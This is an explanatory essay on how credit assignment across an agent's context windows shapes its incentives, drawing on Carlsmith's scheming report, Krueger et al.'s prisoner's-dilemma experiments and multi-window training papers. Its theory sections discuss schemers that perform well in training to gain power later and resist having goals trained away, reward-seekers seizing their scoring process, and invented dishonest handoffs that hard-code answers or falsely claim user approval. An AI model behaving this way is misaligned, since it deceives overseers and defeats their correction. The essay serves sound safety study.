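# What counts as one task for an AI agent that works across many context windows

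## How an agent carries one job across several context windows

A large language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and continues it. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, issues a command (such as opening a file, running a test or searching a database), reads the result and issues the next command, sometimes for hours. At each step, the model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a long job outgrows the window, the software around the model removes old text, and the agent continues from a summary, some notes or the files it has left behind.

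The person who asked for the work sees all of this as one job. What counts as one task is less obvious to people who train such agents or try to predict what they will do. Training scores an agent over some stretch of work, and only the consequences that fall within that stretch count. If the score stops at the end of a context window, the agent gains nothing by preparing for the next one. If the score covers the whole series, a worse result now may be worth accepting for a better one later. This raises the question of whether a series of windows is one task or many, and whether the answer depends on what passes between them.

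### Why the window fills up

Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments of roughly four characters. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and lists its contents: the standing instructions, every message, every tool result, the tool definitions, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The windows of Anthropic's recent models hold 1 million tokens, and those of its older models hold 200,000. The specification in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000.

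A context window is large enough for most conversations, but agents use it up with what their tools return. In *Context engineering*, a worked example for developers who build on Anthropic's models, Isabella He (2026) gave an agent eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each and asked it to compare them. After five steps the context held 335,279 tokens, of which 96.3% came from the documents and 0.1% from the user's request. At that rate, about 24 documents would fill a million-token window.

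The server rejects a request that is longer than the context window, and a model that reaches the limit while writing stops there. With a 200,000-token window, the agent in this example would have stopped at its fourth step, before it could start writing the comparison.

Even within the hard limit, models recall details less reliably as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two causes. One is that the standard architecture relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. The other is that models see fewer long texts than short ones in training. The article describes the decline as gradual and predicts it at every window size. It lists large codebase migrations among the jobs that need special handling.

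Anthropic's product announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* claims that developers no longer need lossy summaries or context clearing. That can be true only for jobs that fit in the window, and Anthropic's own documentation still recommends summarizing as the main strategy for long-running agents. Anthropic's automatic summarizer starts by default at 150,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the 1M-token window, so a window often ends at a threshold somebody chose, before it is full.

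### A library, two windows and one rule

Suppose an agent is moving a software library to a new version. In the first message, the user sets one rule, that the agent must not change the library's public interface (the names and inputs other programs use to call it). The work takes two context windows. Twenty automated checks cover the code the agent converts in the first window, and another 20 cover the code it converts in the second. Suppose for now that none of the 40 checks tests the rule.

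### What crosses from one window to the next

The harness ends one context window and builds the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word for the scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the context management and the guardrails. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, so the agent's information about the earlier window comes only from text that the harness puts in the new one or from files that the agent opens.

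The most common method is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary that the agent continues from. Usually the model itself writes the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can request compaction or let the server start it at a threshold, keep the last few turns word for word, and rewrite the summarizing prompt. When Isabella He added compaction to the document job, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the history, and the context shrank to 5,635 tokens. A search of the summary for six details found all three central facts and none of the three obscure table entries. The obscure entries were chosen because they seemed likely to be lost, and this was a single run, so the result shows that compaction can lose details but not how often it does.

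The summary might omit the interface rule, although a decent one should include it because the rule is short and the user stated it outright. In *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived recipe for developers, OpenAI warns that "subtle constraints may vanish" from summaries and that a bad fact in a summary can mislead later steps. The user can't always check what was kept, because OpenAI's current compaction service carries the state forward in an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read. The service sometimes also retains messages from the old window.

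The alternative is a reset, in which the harness drops the old context and begins a new window from a handoff. A handoff is whatever passes from one window to the next, here typically a file. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic's engineers wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". The new window holds the standing instructions, a prompt and the handoff, and the agent can look at the library's current files, but anything that nobody wrote down is lost. A developer writing on slhck.info prefers this method because a person can read and correct the handoff before work resumes. His template covers the original goal, the work done, the important files, the current state, the next steps and "undocumented gotchas", which are dead ends and odd constraints that an agent discovers but never records in the code.

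A good handoff saves a lot of work. In another run in *Context engineering*, an agent that found a 3,000-token notes file from an earlier session had to read only four of the eight documents, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without the notes, it read all eight, and its context peaked at 333,977 tokens.

In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic describes compaction as letting "the same agent" keep going, while a reset starts "a fresh agent". This distinction doesn't seem to correspond to anything in the model, since in both cases the same weights read a new text. But the text does affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this well enough, so the engineers relied on resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit,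 so they removed the resets.

A harness can also remove old material piece by piece. The mildest method deletes old tool results but keeps a record of each call, so the agent can fetch the results again. In the document job, this freed about 164,000 tokens in one step. OpenAI's archived recipe describes a cruder method that keeps only the last few user messages and everything after them. That could be the worst choice for the library job, because the rule is in the user's first message, which is dropped once the user has sent enough others.

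Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, build a system with the opposite priority. The agent labels stretches of its work as exploration or action. The harness removes finished actions first, because their effects remain in the files, and never removes what the user wrote, so the interface rule would stay intact. But if the agent mislabels a stretch, the harness may remove something the agent still needs. Semenov and Dorofeev report that the agent completed 89 tasks in a row in one session, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. This is encouraging, but it is only one session of their own system. The system complicates the question of units because text leaves the context a little at a time, so no moment counts as the end of a window. It also runs many jobs in one continuous context, unlike the library job, which spreads across two.

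Text that has left the window may still exist elsewhere. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a log of every event, and the agent can retrieve any part of it. An agent in its second window could look up the user's first message there, but it would need some hint that the message contained a rule worth looking for.

### Policy, reward and the textbook episode

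Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent can observe. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model with its current weights, and the agent observes the text in the context window. A *reward* is a number that the training setup assigns to what happened. A *training update* is a small change to the weights that makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than expected and less likely if they were lower.

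"The rewards that followed it" needs an end point. In the simplest textbook form, the total that counts for an action at step *t* is

G_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … + r_T,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *T* is the last step of the episode. An *episode*, in the textbook sense, runs from an initial state to a terminal state, like a game of chess from the opening position to mate or a draw. The next one then starts afresh, however the last one ended.

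The textbook definition doesn't say who sets those two states. In chess the rules set them, but for an agent on a long job, the people who build the training setup do, and they could put *T* at the end of a window or at the end of the job. A window fits the textbook picture poorly in one respect, because a new game of chess begins with the pieces back in place, whereas a context reset changes only what the agent can see. The library's files stay as the first window left them, shortcuts included. Designers can still end the sum of rewards there, but the consequences of the agent's actions continue past that point. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, uses "intuitive episode" for the unit that designers choose to call an episode and "incentivized episode" for the span of consequences to which training actually responds.

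(Semenov and Dorofeev also call their labelled stretches of work "episodes". That is a different use of the word.)

### Where the sum could stop

In an invented example, the library job earns one point of reward for each check that passes. A hasty agent passes all 20 checks in the first window with quick patches and writes nothing down. It then spends most of the second window working out what the patches do, and passes only 10 of that window's checks. A careful agent passes 17 checks in the first window because it stops to clean up and write a handoff, which helps it pass 19 in the second. This conflict between scoring well in the current window and preparing for the next one is common.

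If the unit is a single window, haste earns 20 and care earns 17, so training pushes the first window toward haste. If the unit is the chain, meaning all the windows spent on one job, in order, haste earns 30 and care earns 36, so training favors care. Neither total accounts for the interface rule. An agent that renamed a public function to get a check to pass would score higher either way, because moving *T* changes the period the score covers but not what the grader checks.

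The unit could also be longer than the job. Suppose the agent spends part of the second window on a conversion tool that will speed up the library's next upgrade, a year from now, and this lowers the total to 32. Only a unit that includes next year would favour building the tool. But a unit that long could equally favour things no user would want, such as code that only the same agent can maintain.

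### What "reason to optimize" can mean

The claim that an agent trained window by window has no reason to help the next window can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

A question about the agent's goal may be about the *rewarded goal*, meaning which outcomes raised the score in training and over what span. If the developer has published the training setup, readers can find the answer there. The question may instead be about the *stated goal*, which is the goal written in the current window. Suppose the library agent's handoff reads "make the remaining 20 checks pass" and omits the rule. The stated goal has narrowed between windows, although the model's weights haven't changed. Anyone who can read the handoff can see this, which is one reason encrypted handoffs are a problem.

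The *pursued goal* is what the model has come to aim at. It may be the rewarded goal, whatever goal is stated in the context window, or something that only correlated with reward during training, such as making work look finished. Observers have to infer it from the model's behaviour across many situations, preferably ones where the rewarded and stated goals call for different actions.

It is hard to infer why Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early. Its training may have favoured finishing inside one window, or it may have been responding to the token counts in its context. Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two Claude models to which Anthropic's interface gives the number of remaining tokens after each tool call. Opus 4.5 receives no such count and largely lacked the habit, which fits the second explanation. But the two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would keep the model fixed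 and vary the count.

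## Theory: when a chain of windows is one episode

The span that sets an agent's rewarded goal is also central to *Scheming AIs*, the report in which Carlsmith distinguished his two kinds of episode. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Such a model must care about something that happens after the episode, so he needed to be clear about where an episode ends.

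### Two concepts, applied to a chain

Carlsmith's examples of an *intuitive episode* include a chatbot's conversation with a user. In the library job, designers could call either a single window or the whole job an intuitive episode, but the label alone doesn't determine what training does.

The *incentivized episode* depends on the order of events: the model acts, the consequence occurs, and then an update responds to it. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything after that, so its incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter.

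Anyone with access to the training code could therefore test whether a chain is one episode by checking whether the update for window 1's actions used the result of window 2. The context reset between the windows doesn't affect the answer. If the developer updates the weights as soon as window 1 ends, the checks that pass in window 2 can't influence how strongly training reinforces anything in window 1, even if everyone involved calls the library job a single episode. If the developer instead waits for the job to finish and credits both windows with the total, the incentivized episode includes both windows.

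*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. By that definition, an episode can span several transcripts that determine one shared reward, as when two windows of the library job both receive the score for the whole job. A single transcript can also contain more than one episode. The essay gives the example of a model that has to confess afterwards to any cheating and receives a separate reward for the confession. Similarly, if a grader scores the handoff summary at the end of window 1 on its own, writing that summary is a separate episode.

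### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a unit for which "we can know by definition" that training doesn't directly push the model to care about anything after it ends. A reader's comment under his section objects that no unit shorter than the whole of training fits that description. The commenter argues that designers could reward signs that a model cares about the distant future or, with good enough tools for reading its internals, reward the caring itself. Training would then push toward a long-range goal about as directly as it can push toward anything, even though every reward arrived within minutes.

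The commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode". We know which stretch of events drives the updates, but we can't settle by definition what those updates encourage. For training to push toward a longer-term goal, models with that goal need only be more common among those that score well within the episode. On this view, the important thing is how robust that correlation is, and calling a pressure "direct" mostly describes how obvious it is to us.

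Nobody replied to the comment on the page, but Carlsmith concedes part of it in his text. He allows that a longer-range goal can earn more reward within the episode than a shorter one. It may be simpler, which frees effort for the task, or supervisors may reward whatever they expect to raise long-term profit. In such cases, he finds it natural to say that training directly pushes the model toward the longer-range goal. He still classes the goal as reaching beyond the episode, because training updates the model before the profit arrives. He excludes supervisors' predictions from the definition in a footnote, and admits that making the definition exact might be tricky.

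The objection seems right about the words "by definition", as the library job shows. Suppose the update for window 1 ignores window 2, but a grader reads the handoff when window 1 ends and adds points if it looks useful. No result from window 2 can affect the update, so the incentivized episode is one window long. Training still pushes the agent to write for window 2, or at least to write what a grader would consider useful. The concept still holds in a narrower, causal sense, since it determines which results can affect the update but not which goals the model forms.

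### The credit that a window receives

A formula makes the span adjustable. Let R_j be the reward that the agent earns in window j of a chain with n windows. The return credited to window k is

G_k = Σ_{j=k}^{n} β^(j−k) R_j = R_k + β R_{k+1} + β² R_{k+2} + … + β^(n−k) R_n,

where β is a number from 0 to 1. It sets how much a reward shrinks with each reset that lies between it and window k. Redwood Research gives the same formula for single actions, with the discount written as γ. At β = 0 only the window's own reward is left (taking β⁰ as 1), so the window is the unit. At β = 1 every later reward counts in full, and the chain is the unit.

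Suppose the library job has a harder stretch, again with invented numbers. Without a note, the agent passes 12 checks in window 1 and 8 in window 2. If it spends part of window 1 writing a careful note, it passes 10 in window 1 and 14 in window 2.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Credit to window 1 at β = 0 | at β = 1/3 | at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the note | 12 | 8 | 12 | 14⅔ | 20 |
| Write the note | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14⅔ | 24 |

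Writing the note loses 2 checks now and gains 6 later, so training favours it when 6β > 2, or β > 1/3. The earlier example of the hasty and the careful agent happens to have the same threshold, because care lost 3 checks there and gained 9.

If the same 6 checks arrived in window 3, β would have to be higher for training to favour the note. The condition would be 6β² > 2, or β above about 0.58. At β = 0.5, training favours a note that helps window 2 (a credit of 3 against a loss of 2) and disfavours one that helps only window 3 (1.5 against 2). It is hard to say whether such a chain is one episode. It is by the causal definition, because every later result has some effect on the update. Yet the agent would learn to skip the note that helps only window 3, just as it would if nothing beyond window 1 counted. The incentivized episode includes every result that can affect the update, however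 little weight β gives it.

An intermediate β doesn't by itself create a conflict between the windows. The formula can be rewritten as G_1 = R_1 + βG_2, so for a given R_1, whatever raises window 2's credited return also raises window 1's, as long as β is above zero. Redwood Research makes the equivalent point about single actions, that under this kind of discounting an agent can be willing at each step to leave control to the next. The two returns still favor different amounts of effort on the note, because any effort window 1 spends on it raises G_2 but lowers R_1.

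The sum includes no penalty for a dishonest note, just as it includes none for a broken interface rule. Suppose the note lists answers for window 2 to hard-code, so that 14 checks pass even though the conversion doesn't work. The credit at β = 1 is 24, the same as for the careful note. A note falsely claiming that the user approved a change to the public interface could earn as much credit if it saves window 2 from having to undo the change.

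### Why a note without credit gets no push

The value of β can matter even though an agent that writes good notes collects more reward over the whole job. After talking to reinforcement-learning researchers, Carlsmith concludes that for at least some algorithms, this extra reward does not guarantee that training will favour note-writing. He calls his own understanding of the reason hazy, but the calculation that shows it is short.

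A policy-gradient method is a training method that adjusts the weights directly toward actions with high returns. For an action a that follows a history h, it moves the weights in proportion to

∇ log π(a | h) × G.

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and G is the return credited to it. The term ∇ log π(a | h), known as the score function, is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. Averaged over all the actions the policy might have chosen, the score function is zero:

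Σ_a π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σ_a ∇π(a | h) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities always add up to one, so no change of weights can make every action more likely at once, and the pushes cancel. They still cancel when multiplied by any amount that doesn't depend on which action the agent takes.

Suppose that writing the note does not lower the return from window 1 and that β = 0. The credited return then averages 12 checks whether or not the agent writes the note, so the expected update to note-writing is zero. Training does use the 6 extra checks in window 2, but it credits them to the actions in window 2. The updates for those actions treat the note as part of the history h, not as a choice.

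For a choice between two options the result has a simple general form. If a single weight sets the probability p of writing the note, through the usual S-shaped logistic function, the expected push toward writing is

p(1 − p) × (credit with the note − credit without it).

With the numbers in the table, the push is p(1 − p)(6β − 2). For an agent that writes the note half the time, it is −0.5 at β = 0 and +1 at β = 1. Window-only credit therefore discourages a note that lowers the current window's reward and has no effect on a note that leaves that reward unchanged.

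When the expected push on free notes is zero, the agent keeps whatever habit of writing them it had before this training, though the habit may drift because single updates are noisy even when they average to zero. All the windows also run on the same weights, so if training rewards clear explanations in some other task, the change may carry over to handoffs.

The identity also resolves a doubt that Carlsmith raises in a footnote. He imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If today's agent inherited 10 points, it ends with 10 or 11, and if it inherited nothing, it ends with 0 or 1. Suppose it can't tell whether it inherited points. When it did, it ends with far more than expected, and Carlsmith wonders whether training would then reinforce generosity.

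If lucky and unlucky days are equally common and the agent is generous half the time, it expects 5.5 points. A generous act scores 4.5 above that on lucky days and 5.5 below it on unlucky ones, an average of −0.5. A selfish act scores 5.5 above and 4.5 below, an average of +0.5. Single updates can reinforce generosity, as he suspected, but the inheritance helps both acts equally, so it doesn't affect these averages, and the updates push the agent toward selfishness overall.

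### How later results can get in anyway

The cancellation holds only under certain conditions, and a training setup can break them unintentionally. For example, many methods train a second estimator to forecast future reward. If the developer adds its forecast for window 2 to the return of window 1, a good note raises window 1's credit before window 2 has begun. This has the same weakness as the grader who reads the handoff, because the agent gains by writing whatever raises the forecast.

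Comparison groups are another. Some methods, such as GRPO, sample several attempts at a task and credit each with its score minus the group's average. Redwood Research notes that an attempt would gain if it found a way to sabotage the others in its group. A chain could produce a milder version. If a developer put both windows of the library job into one group, window 1 would score 2 above the average without the note (12 against 10) and 2 below it with the note (10 against 12). The note's help to window 2 would count against window 1.

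Whether a chain of windows is one episode also depends on the form of the handoff. Carlsmith warns against treating the prediction of each token as an episode. In a transformer, the computation at one token feeds into the predictions of later tokens, so training shapes the earlier computation to improve the later predictions. Something similar could happen between windows if the handoff is encoded state, meaning numbers that pass directly from one window's computation to the next. Derivatives can flow back through those numbers, so window 2's reward would train the part of the model that wrote the state in window 1, even at β = 0, unless the designers block the flow. Derivatives can't flow back through a handoff in ordinary text, because the model picks each word by a random draw, so window 2's reward can affect the training of window 1 only through the credited return.

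### The experiment with a prisoner's dilemma

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which learning algorithms respond to rewards outside the credited return. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would come to show the behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, like the incentive to write the note in the library job at β = 0.

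Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It observes nothing, chooses to cooperate or defect at each step, and receives a reward that depends on the current move and the one before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whichever move the agent made at the previous step, defecting raises its immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −1/2. If each step were a window, cooperation would be the better choice at any β above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues wanted learners that ignore the future, so they used the equivalent of β = 0 and counted cooperation as a failure, although a designer who wants good handoffs would count it as a success.

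With REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the agents almost always learned to defect, as the score-function argument predicts. The previous move determines one part of the reward, and the current move determines the other. The first part is the same for both actions, so it cancels. On the second part, defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating. If q is the probability of defecting, the expected push toward defection is therefore q(1 − q)/2, which stays positive until the agent always defects.

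Q-learning behaved less predictably. In the version tested, the agent keeps a running average of the reward from each action, usually picks the action with the higher average, and picks at random 10% of the time. The discount was again zero. Even so, 10 of 30 runs produced agents that kept cooperating. Those whose runs were plotted cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

This happens because the averages pool rewards from different situations. An agent that repeats one action for long stretches mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, although defection is better after either move. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. In the other runs, defection averaged about −0.45 and cooperation about −0.92.

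Krueger and colleagues got this result by giving each agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixing the starting state as cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The cooperation was still there after 50,000 steps, though the researchers had no proof that it would last forever.

This problem may matter less for agents that can read their handoffs. If the toy agent could see its previous move and kept a separate average for each case, defection would have the higher average in both. A readable handoff gives a language-model agent some of that information. But the handoff may leave things out, such as a shortcut in a file the agent hasn't opened, and a method that pools its averages could still credit an action for good conditions the agent inherited.

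### Outer loops

Population-based training adds an outer loop of selection around the ordinary updates, which form the inner loop. It trains many learners in parallel and compares them after every few steps. Copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the method then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues kept REINFORCE with a discount of zero in the inner loop and ranked the learners by their reward on the last step before each comparison. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons.

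They offer two explanations. One is that the outer loop may respond to results over a longer stretch than any single update does. To test this, they replaced the copying with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward of the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as the explanation predicts. But population-based training produced cooperation even with a comparison after every step, so a longer horizon can't fully explain the cooperation.

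Their other explanation is that a learner's present and past actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it usually starts from a good position that it created itself. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because it starts from a position that a cooperator left, while the original defector earns −1/2 and drops to the bottom. The score-function argument doesn't apply because it compares two actions from the same starting point, whereas the outer loop compares whole learners, including the effects of their past behavior.

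Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the learners among copies of the environment so that each one left its benefits to a different learner. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE, although it was still as high as 20% with 10 learners and a comparison after every step. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The counterpart for long jobs would be to have a different model pick up each handoff. That would weaken an outer loop's pressure toward both useful notes and collusion between windows, so a designer would want it only if collusion were the bigger worry.

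The effect also appeared in a simulated news recommender whose suggestions could change what users liked and which users stayed. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and context swapping didn't reduce it. The simulation suggests that the effect isn't limited to the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real service, because the researchers built in the possibility of drift.

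An outer loop can be an informal selection process. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, training along the way, and the designers then keep the one that does best in the last game. Any agent that could sacrifice early games to improve its last one would have an advantage. Carlsmith extends the point to "grad student descent", in which researchers try several training methods and keep the ones that work.

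A developer of long-running agents could easily treat the window as the unit in every gradient update but the chain as the unit when choosing which model to release. Suppose a team trains eight versions of its model with window-only credit and releases the version that finishes the most library jobs. A version that habitually writes the note passes 24 checks per job and a version that skips it passes 20, so the team picks the version that writes it.

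Carlsmith expects informal loops of this kind to be weak compared with gradient descent, weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. Choosing one of eight versions is a small amount of selection next to thousands of updates, but the comparison depends on what those updates do. If writing the note lowers reward in the current window, and training credits only that window, the updates discourage the habit in all eight versions, and the team may have no note-writer left to choose. If the note doesn't affect that reward, the habit can drift during training, so the versions may differ and the team's choice of which to release can select for or against it.

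Redwood Research gives more weight to selection by developers, though its concern is different. If a company keeps retraining and discarding models until it no longer notices anything wrong, it may favour models that aim to be deployed, even if they get somewhat less reward as a result. Such a model would have reason to care about results well past any training episode.

### Whether long episodes produce longer goals

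If chain credit yields better handoffs, designers have a reason to lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith considers whether this makes a model more likely to form goals that outlast the episode. In his example, episodes last a month, so training pushes the model to attend to consequences up to a month away but gives it no direct reason to care about anything later. Training also penalizes the model if it sacrifices reward within the month for something in the far future. The same reasoning applies to five-minute episodes, so the basic argument against expecting such goals is equally strong for both lengths.

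Nevertheless, Carlsmith thinks the probability goes up "at least somewhat". His most concrete reason is that a model that has practised on long episodes is used to reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better. If it developed a goal with no time limit, it would already have many of the abilities needed to pursue it. He also has an intuition, which he says he doesn't know how to justify, that a model is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely if it already cares about the next month than if it cares about the next five minutes. Simplicity doesn't seem to justify this, since "a month" is not obviously a more complicated limit than "five minutes".

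The other way to get long-range behaviour is to keep episodes short and reward actions that supervisors expect to have good results later. Carlsmith considers this risky as well. A supervisor's forecast is a noisier signal than the actual outcome, which makes it harder to distinguish between long-term goals in training. The same problem arises on a small scale in grading handoffs, where the grader can see that a note looks thorough but may not be able to tell whether its writer was aiming at a working library or at passing checks. Carlsmith concludes overall that both methods make goals beyond the episode more likely.

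A model might also form such goals when all its episodes are short. Carlsmith observes that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a maths problem within five minutes may still have the goal that someone solves it after the five minutes are up. During training, the goals with and without the time limit usually recommend the same actions, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Designers can distinguish them by offering the model a chance to give up reward now for results later, and training it to refuse. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-range goals might refuse the trade to keep those goals from being trained away.

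Carlsmith adds that the incentivized episode is a span of calendar time, while a model may track something else, such as tokens, clicks or simulated steps. In a chain of windows, the mismatch could be considerable. A limit learned as "before the context runs out" would restart at every reset, and one learned as "until the task is done" could last for as many windows as the task takes, so neither matches calendar time. He thinks this uncertainty about what a model tracks makes goals beyond the episode more likely, since only a limit that tracks calendar time would reliably keep a goal within the episode.

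All of this is argument, and much of it is openly tentative. For the library job, extending the episode from one window to two is a small change, and the benefit of a better handoff is clear. The concern grows with the length of the chain, because a model that is trained with credit for results across hundreds of windows gets a lot of practice at planning far ahead.

### Deployment without further updates

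When a user runs the library job on a finished model, the weights no longer change, so nothing that happens in window 2 can reinforce or discourage what the agent did in window 1. The incentivized episode is the span over which results counted during training, so renaming the job or improving the summary afterward can't lengthen it.

The same agent can still behave differently in two deployed chains, because it reads a different context in each and generalizes from its training to that context. Suppose training credited each window separately. If the prompt in deployment reads "this is session 2 of 5; leave the project in good order for session 3", the agent may write careful notes because it learned elsewhere to follow instructions. If the prompt describes only the current batch of checks, the same agent may rush. Conversely, a model trained with credit for the whole chain may fail to write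 a note if nothing in the context suggests that the job will continue.

A model that aims at reward itself is harder to predict in deployment, because there is no reward for it to obtain. Redwood Research considers this case ambiguous. The model might act as though it were still in training, in case it is, or it might give more weight to its other motives as it becomes more confident that no training update will follow.

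The risk would then depend partly on how long the agent thinks the episode is. If it expected a score after one short task, it would rarely have time to seize control of the scoring process. If it thought the whole deployment was one episode, it would have many more actions in which to try. A handoff that presents hundreds of windows as one continuous effort might encourage that belief, although no experiment described here tests this.

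Developers can restart the process by training on logs from deployment. The update then assigns credit, by whatever rule they choose, to windows that may have ended weeks earlier.

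## Training experiments in which every window shares the final reward

Since 2025, several groups have trained language-model agents on jobs that take more than one context window. The simplest way to treat the whole chain of windows as one task is to score the job once, at the end, and give every window that score. This is shared credit, and researchers often call its most basic form broadcasting.

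### One score, copied to every window

In the library job, the training setup would let the agent run the whole job, with one compaction in the middle, and then cut the run into two training examples. Window 1 starts with the user's message and ends with the summary. Window 2 starts with the user's message plus the summary and ends with the converted library. A grader would score the finished library once, and the setup would use that score to update the weights on both examples.

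Most of these experiments use GRPO with its comparison groups. Suppose the agent tries the library job eight times and succeeds twice. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and a failed one about −0.58. Every token the agent wrote in a successful attempt gets +1.73, whichever window it is in. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes this as the usual objective for training with compaction.

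Splitting a run into windows doesn't change what training optimizes. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* that the policy gradient for the final reward is a sum with one part per window. Each part multiplies the final reward by the score functions of the actions in that window, given only the text the agent could see there. Software built for single windows can therefore process the parts separately. In the earlier formula, this is the case where β = 1 and all the reward comes in the last window.

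*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls each window an "individual training episode", which can mislead. That makes each window an intuitive episode in Carlsmith's sense, but the incentivized episode is the whole chain, because the update for window 1 depends on the answer given in the last window.

### Whether the score also trains the handoff

In ReSum, a separate model with 30 billion parameters writes the agent's summaries, and its weights stay fixed while the agent trains. Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned it beforehand on more than 9,000 summaries by a larger model. Their training method, ReSum-GRPO, gives the shared advantage to everything the agent writes. This can't improve the summarizer, but it can teach the agent to collect evidence that summarizes well and to continue from a summary.

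Wu and colleagues trained web-search agents of three sizes on 1,000 questions, with windows of 32,000 tokens. They emphasize the smallest agent's rise from 8.2% to 20.5% on BrowseComp-zh, a set of hard search questions in Chinese. Training on chains of windows accounts for only 3.2 points of that rise. The agent reached 13.7% with summaries and no training, and 17.3% when it was trained in single windows and given summaries only at test time. Across three agents and three benchmarks, training on chains with ReSum-GRPO beat this single-window control by an average of 2.4 points, with differences from −0.6 to +5.2. That gain isn't purely an effect of shared credit, because the control also had no practice at continuing from summaries.

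Lu and colleagues also trained the summaries. Under their method, SUPO, the agent writes its own summary, and the summary's tokens receive the same advantage as the agent's other actions. They tested it on CodeGym, where an agent solves programming problems by calling supplied functions. An agent trained with SUPO, using up to eight windows of 4,000 tokens, solved 47.7% of 128 problems, while one trained with ordinary GRPO, using a single 32,000-token window, solved 44.5%. The difference is four problems, but each SUPO window was one-eighth as long.

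On BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs search questions with a fixed collection of documents, the SUPO agent answered 53% of 100 test questions and the GRPO agent answered 39%. This comparison is less even, since the SUPO agent could use three windows of 64,000 tokens and the GRPO agent only one. The SUPO agent made 19.2 tool calls per question, compared with 6.7 for the GRPO agent.

SUPO compares each attempt's score with a group average in which every attempt counts once. The alternative is to count a score once per window, which gives long attempts more weight in the average. If an attempt with four windows succeeds and an attempt with one window fails, counting by attempt gives advantages of +1 and −1, while counting by window gives +0.5 and −2. Each window of the successful attempt is then reinforced only half as strongly. Counting by window lowered accuracy to 42.1% on CodeGym and 49% on BrowseComp-Plus.

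SUPO leaves an attempt out of the update if it reaches the limit on steps or summaries without giving an answer. Lu and colleagues argue that treating these attempts as failures would discourage everything in them, including good summaries, and that the agent might stop summarizing. When these attempts were included in the update, accuracy was 45.3% and 44%.

The summaries changed during training. In one CodeGym problem, the agent had to compare 13 students' heights pair by pair and count the pairs in which the later student was taller. Before training, the agent wrote a summary that gave a running count of 28 and an instruction to compare the remaining pairs, but didn't identify them. After training, it gave a count of 41 and named (5,7) as the next pair. That count is correct for a restart at (5,7), although the summary misstates the last pair compared. This is one example chosen by the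 researchers, but it shows the kind of detail that a shared score could reinforce, because the agent needs to know where to start in the next window.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the same rule for Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. The final reward goes to every token the model produced in the chain, including its summaries. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same for the later model. Composer is given an instruction hardly longer than "Please summarize the conversation" and writes summaries of about 1,000 tokens. Cursor compared it with a baseline that uses an instruction of thousands of tokens and writes summaries averaging more than 5,000. According to Cassano and Rush, the trained summaries halved the error caused by compaction, whether compaction began at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. Cursor measured this on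 its internal benchmark, so the result needs an outside check.

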